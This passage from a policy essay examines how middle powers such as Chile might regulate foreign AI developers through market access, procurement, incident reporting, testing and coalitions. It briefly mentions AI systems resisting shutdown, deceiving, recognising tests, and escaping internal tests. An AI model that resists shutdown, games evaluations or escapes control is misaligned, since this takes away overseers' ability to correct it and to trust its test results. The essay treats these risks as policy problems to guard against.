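A developer will usually accept a rule if meeting it costs less than leaving the market. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in profit in one country. It would probably accept a testing rule that cost $10 million, but if the country demanded a change to the model that cost $300 million, the developer would do better to leave. If ten similar countries demanded the same change, the developer would probably make it, because the change would still cost $300 million and leaving all ten markets would lose it $2 billion a year.

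This is the basic argument for joint rules. The calculation leaves out bargaining, since a company might abandon the first country at a loss to discourage the other nine. It also assumes that one change would satisfy all ten countries. The EU and South Korea already differ on something as simple as a compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure.

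Experts also disagree about whether such conditions would make the model itself safer. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and send fuller paperwork to the countries that ask for it. The other is that developers have to build serious safety measures into the model, and adapting it to each market costs so much that they follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. Each view probably holds for some rules. A requirement to hand over test results would mainly inform the country that imposed it, while a requirement to train a model to resist misuse in every language would also help people elsewhere.

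*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies jointly open their markets only to AI that meets verifiable safety standards, blocking uncertified agent services at a "digital border." Developers would then compete to be safe, because they could not sell there otherwise. The plan would be strongest if the United States, the largest democratic market, joined, but that is unlikely at present. A digital border would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

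Even Leicht accepts that foreign markets have some influence on the pace of AI. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed AI's spread and cut revenue, American and Chinese developers would still have their home markets, but investors would be less ambitious. Slowing frontier development this way would have a serious drawback, because the countries with the rules would also give up some of AI's benefits.

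### Users, incidents and tests

Governments have the most power over organisations they already supervise. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI from financial regulators. All five are guidance, but 15 of their 21 provisions are backed by a regulator's enforcement powers. A bank that ignores a letter from its supervisor can expect to be asked about it at the next inspection.

Governments can also set safety conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI requires checks before a ministry uses a system and again after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales makes its agencies ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Agencies may lack the skill to answer, but they then have to ask the supplier. These conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and they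 attract less opposition than a law because every customer may choose what to buy.

Reporting duties are the most promising way to reach developers. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty complete if it states who must receive the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in their sample have no reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions in the sample state both a deadline and a consequence, and the only one outside EU law covers AI in Brazil's courts. The EU is the only one of the twenty that places a binding duty on developers to report serious AI incidents.

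Some countries use older reporting systems, such as those for data breaches or financial crime. These are quick to adopt but cover only the events they were designed for. In the Medicare case, the government believed the agent had obtained no personal information, so a rule about leaked personal data might not have applied. A dedicated reporting duty would cost developers fairly little and would not delay a product, so they would have little reason to leave a market over it.

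A country with no power to punish a foreign developer could share its incident records with a regulator that has that power. Schwab and colleagues suggest the EU's AI Office, which can demand information, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the European market. But the partner with more money and staff tends to choose the priorities, and the AI Office is itself short of resources.

Testing can reduce risk directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. When a developer fixes one, the model becomes safer everywhere, including in countries that didn't pay for the test. But public testing is small in scale. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes that the £100 million over two years that Britain first promised AISI is less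 than the big private laboratories spend in a week.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A government with no power over a developer could still act on its public body's findings, for example by barring banks and ministries from using a model until the developer fixes a serious flaw that the body found. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can attach consequences to test results in this way before they agree on which abilities to prohibit. The public body would still need a copy of the model to test, and outside evaluators report that they often get days with a model when they want weeks.

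### An example: an American agent in Chile

Chile has about 20 million people, no institute for testing models, and an AI bill that local experts do not expect to pass in its present form. Suppose that an American developer sells a new AI agent there, and a bank in Santiago uses it to answer customers and move their money. Chile could set conditions like these:

| What Chile could require | What officials could check | What they could not verify |
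|---|---|---|
| A local representative, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Whether a report follows an incident that Chileans notice | Whether the developer hides incidents that nobody else sees |
| The developer's test results before sale | Whether they cover the required dangers | Whether the developer left out bad results, or the model recognised the test |
| Access for outside testers | How the agent behaves in Spanish with its safeguards on | What a stolen copy could do without them |
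| Payment limits, activity logs and an off switch at the bank | Nearly all of it, by inspection | Whether the same agent is causing trouble abroad |
| Secure training and internal testing | Certificates and written procedures | What happens inside the developer's data centre |

The fourth condition is the easiest to enforce, because the bank is in Chile and a regulator already supervises it. Chile could also enforce it if the bank had downloaded an open-weight model, in which case there might be no developer to hold to the first three. If the American company refused to hand over its test results, Chile could forbid the sale, and the bank would have to choose another agent or wait.

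To meet the third condition, Chile would need expert testers, whom it could hire or borrow. It could accept a report from AISI or another institute, as a small country might rely on a larger one's approval of a medicine. It would then depend on that institute's access to the model. Developers also change their models after release, so the bank might soon be using a version that nobody had tested.

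The last condition is the hardest to verify and the most relevant to loss of control. Researchers are working on hardware and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much computing power a developer used without revealing the model's weights. Even if these methods work, they won't show whether an agent has escaped from an internal test. Chile would need to trust evaluators who work inside the laboratory to report an escape.

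These conditions would protect the bank's customers fairly well but would do very little to stop the developer from losing control of its next model in California.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that middle powers can keep some choice over the technology by working together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help them cooperate. The two papers disagree about what such a group should use its power for.

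Some middle powers make things that frontier developers need, such as advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals with about $10 million in funding, lists the chip supply chain among the roles these countries could play. Leicht agrees that the supply chain gives them real leverage but calls using that leverage "economically suicidal". Taiwan and South Korea get much of their income from chips and rely on American military protection.

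Forethought, a research organisation, argues that US allies have a friendlier kind of leverage because the United States needs their help to reach superintelligence before China. In return, they might win a share of the benefits. They would find it much harder to use this leverage to slow development, because it would come from helping one side go faster.

Campaigners at Conjecture and ControlAI have considered a far more drastic plan, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure unless the United States made concessions on safety. Leicht admires their honesty about what it would take, but points out that the plan leaves no way to reverse course and rewards any member that abandons it. It would also risk a serious conflict between allies to prevent a danger whose likelihood nobody can measure.

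A coalition could instead build its own frontier models. Leicht favoured this in an interview with Reed and estimated it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, 25 times the annual fund some Indians proposed after the June cut-off. Governments would borrow for a project with no business case, and Washington might press them to stop.

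If the coalition's laboratory succeeded, it would protect members' access to AI and give them a seat at any negotiation between frontier powers. It would also add another competitor to the race. That seems a fair concern if the aim is to reduce the risk, though Leicht dismisses it as a bad reason for safety campaigners to hesitate. The effect on risk would depend largely on whether the coalition accepted limits on its laboratory from the start.

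Middle powers could also help the United States and China reach an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats those two countries as essential and expects others to join later, perhaps in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Each party would want assurance that the others had no secret projects. Neutral inspectors might provide some of that assurance. South Korea already hopes to play this role, and the Astralis Foundation wants researchers to explore it.

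Agreement may have to wait for a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that binding cooperation on AI is close to impossible in normal times. They point out that governments agreed on nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl and on stricter bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis. They published the paper in March, and the summer's events fit their view quite well. Small incidents produced modest results, including Australia's six duties and the American–Chinese channel for warnings.

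Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare now, with draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, emergency powers for AI safety institutes, agreed procedures for shutting down models, and direct contacts between experts. Middle powers can prepare most of this without permission from Washington or Beijing, and some of it is simple. After the Medicare breach, Australia lost five days because one agency was slow to pass OpenAI's message to another. Any government could check now whether its own agencies would pass on such a message faster.
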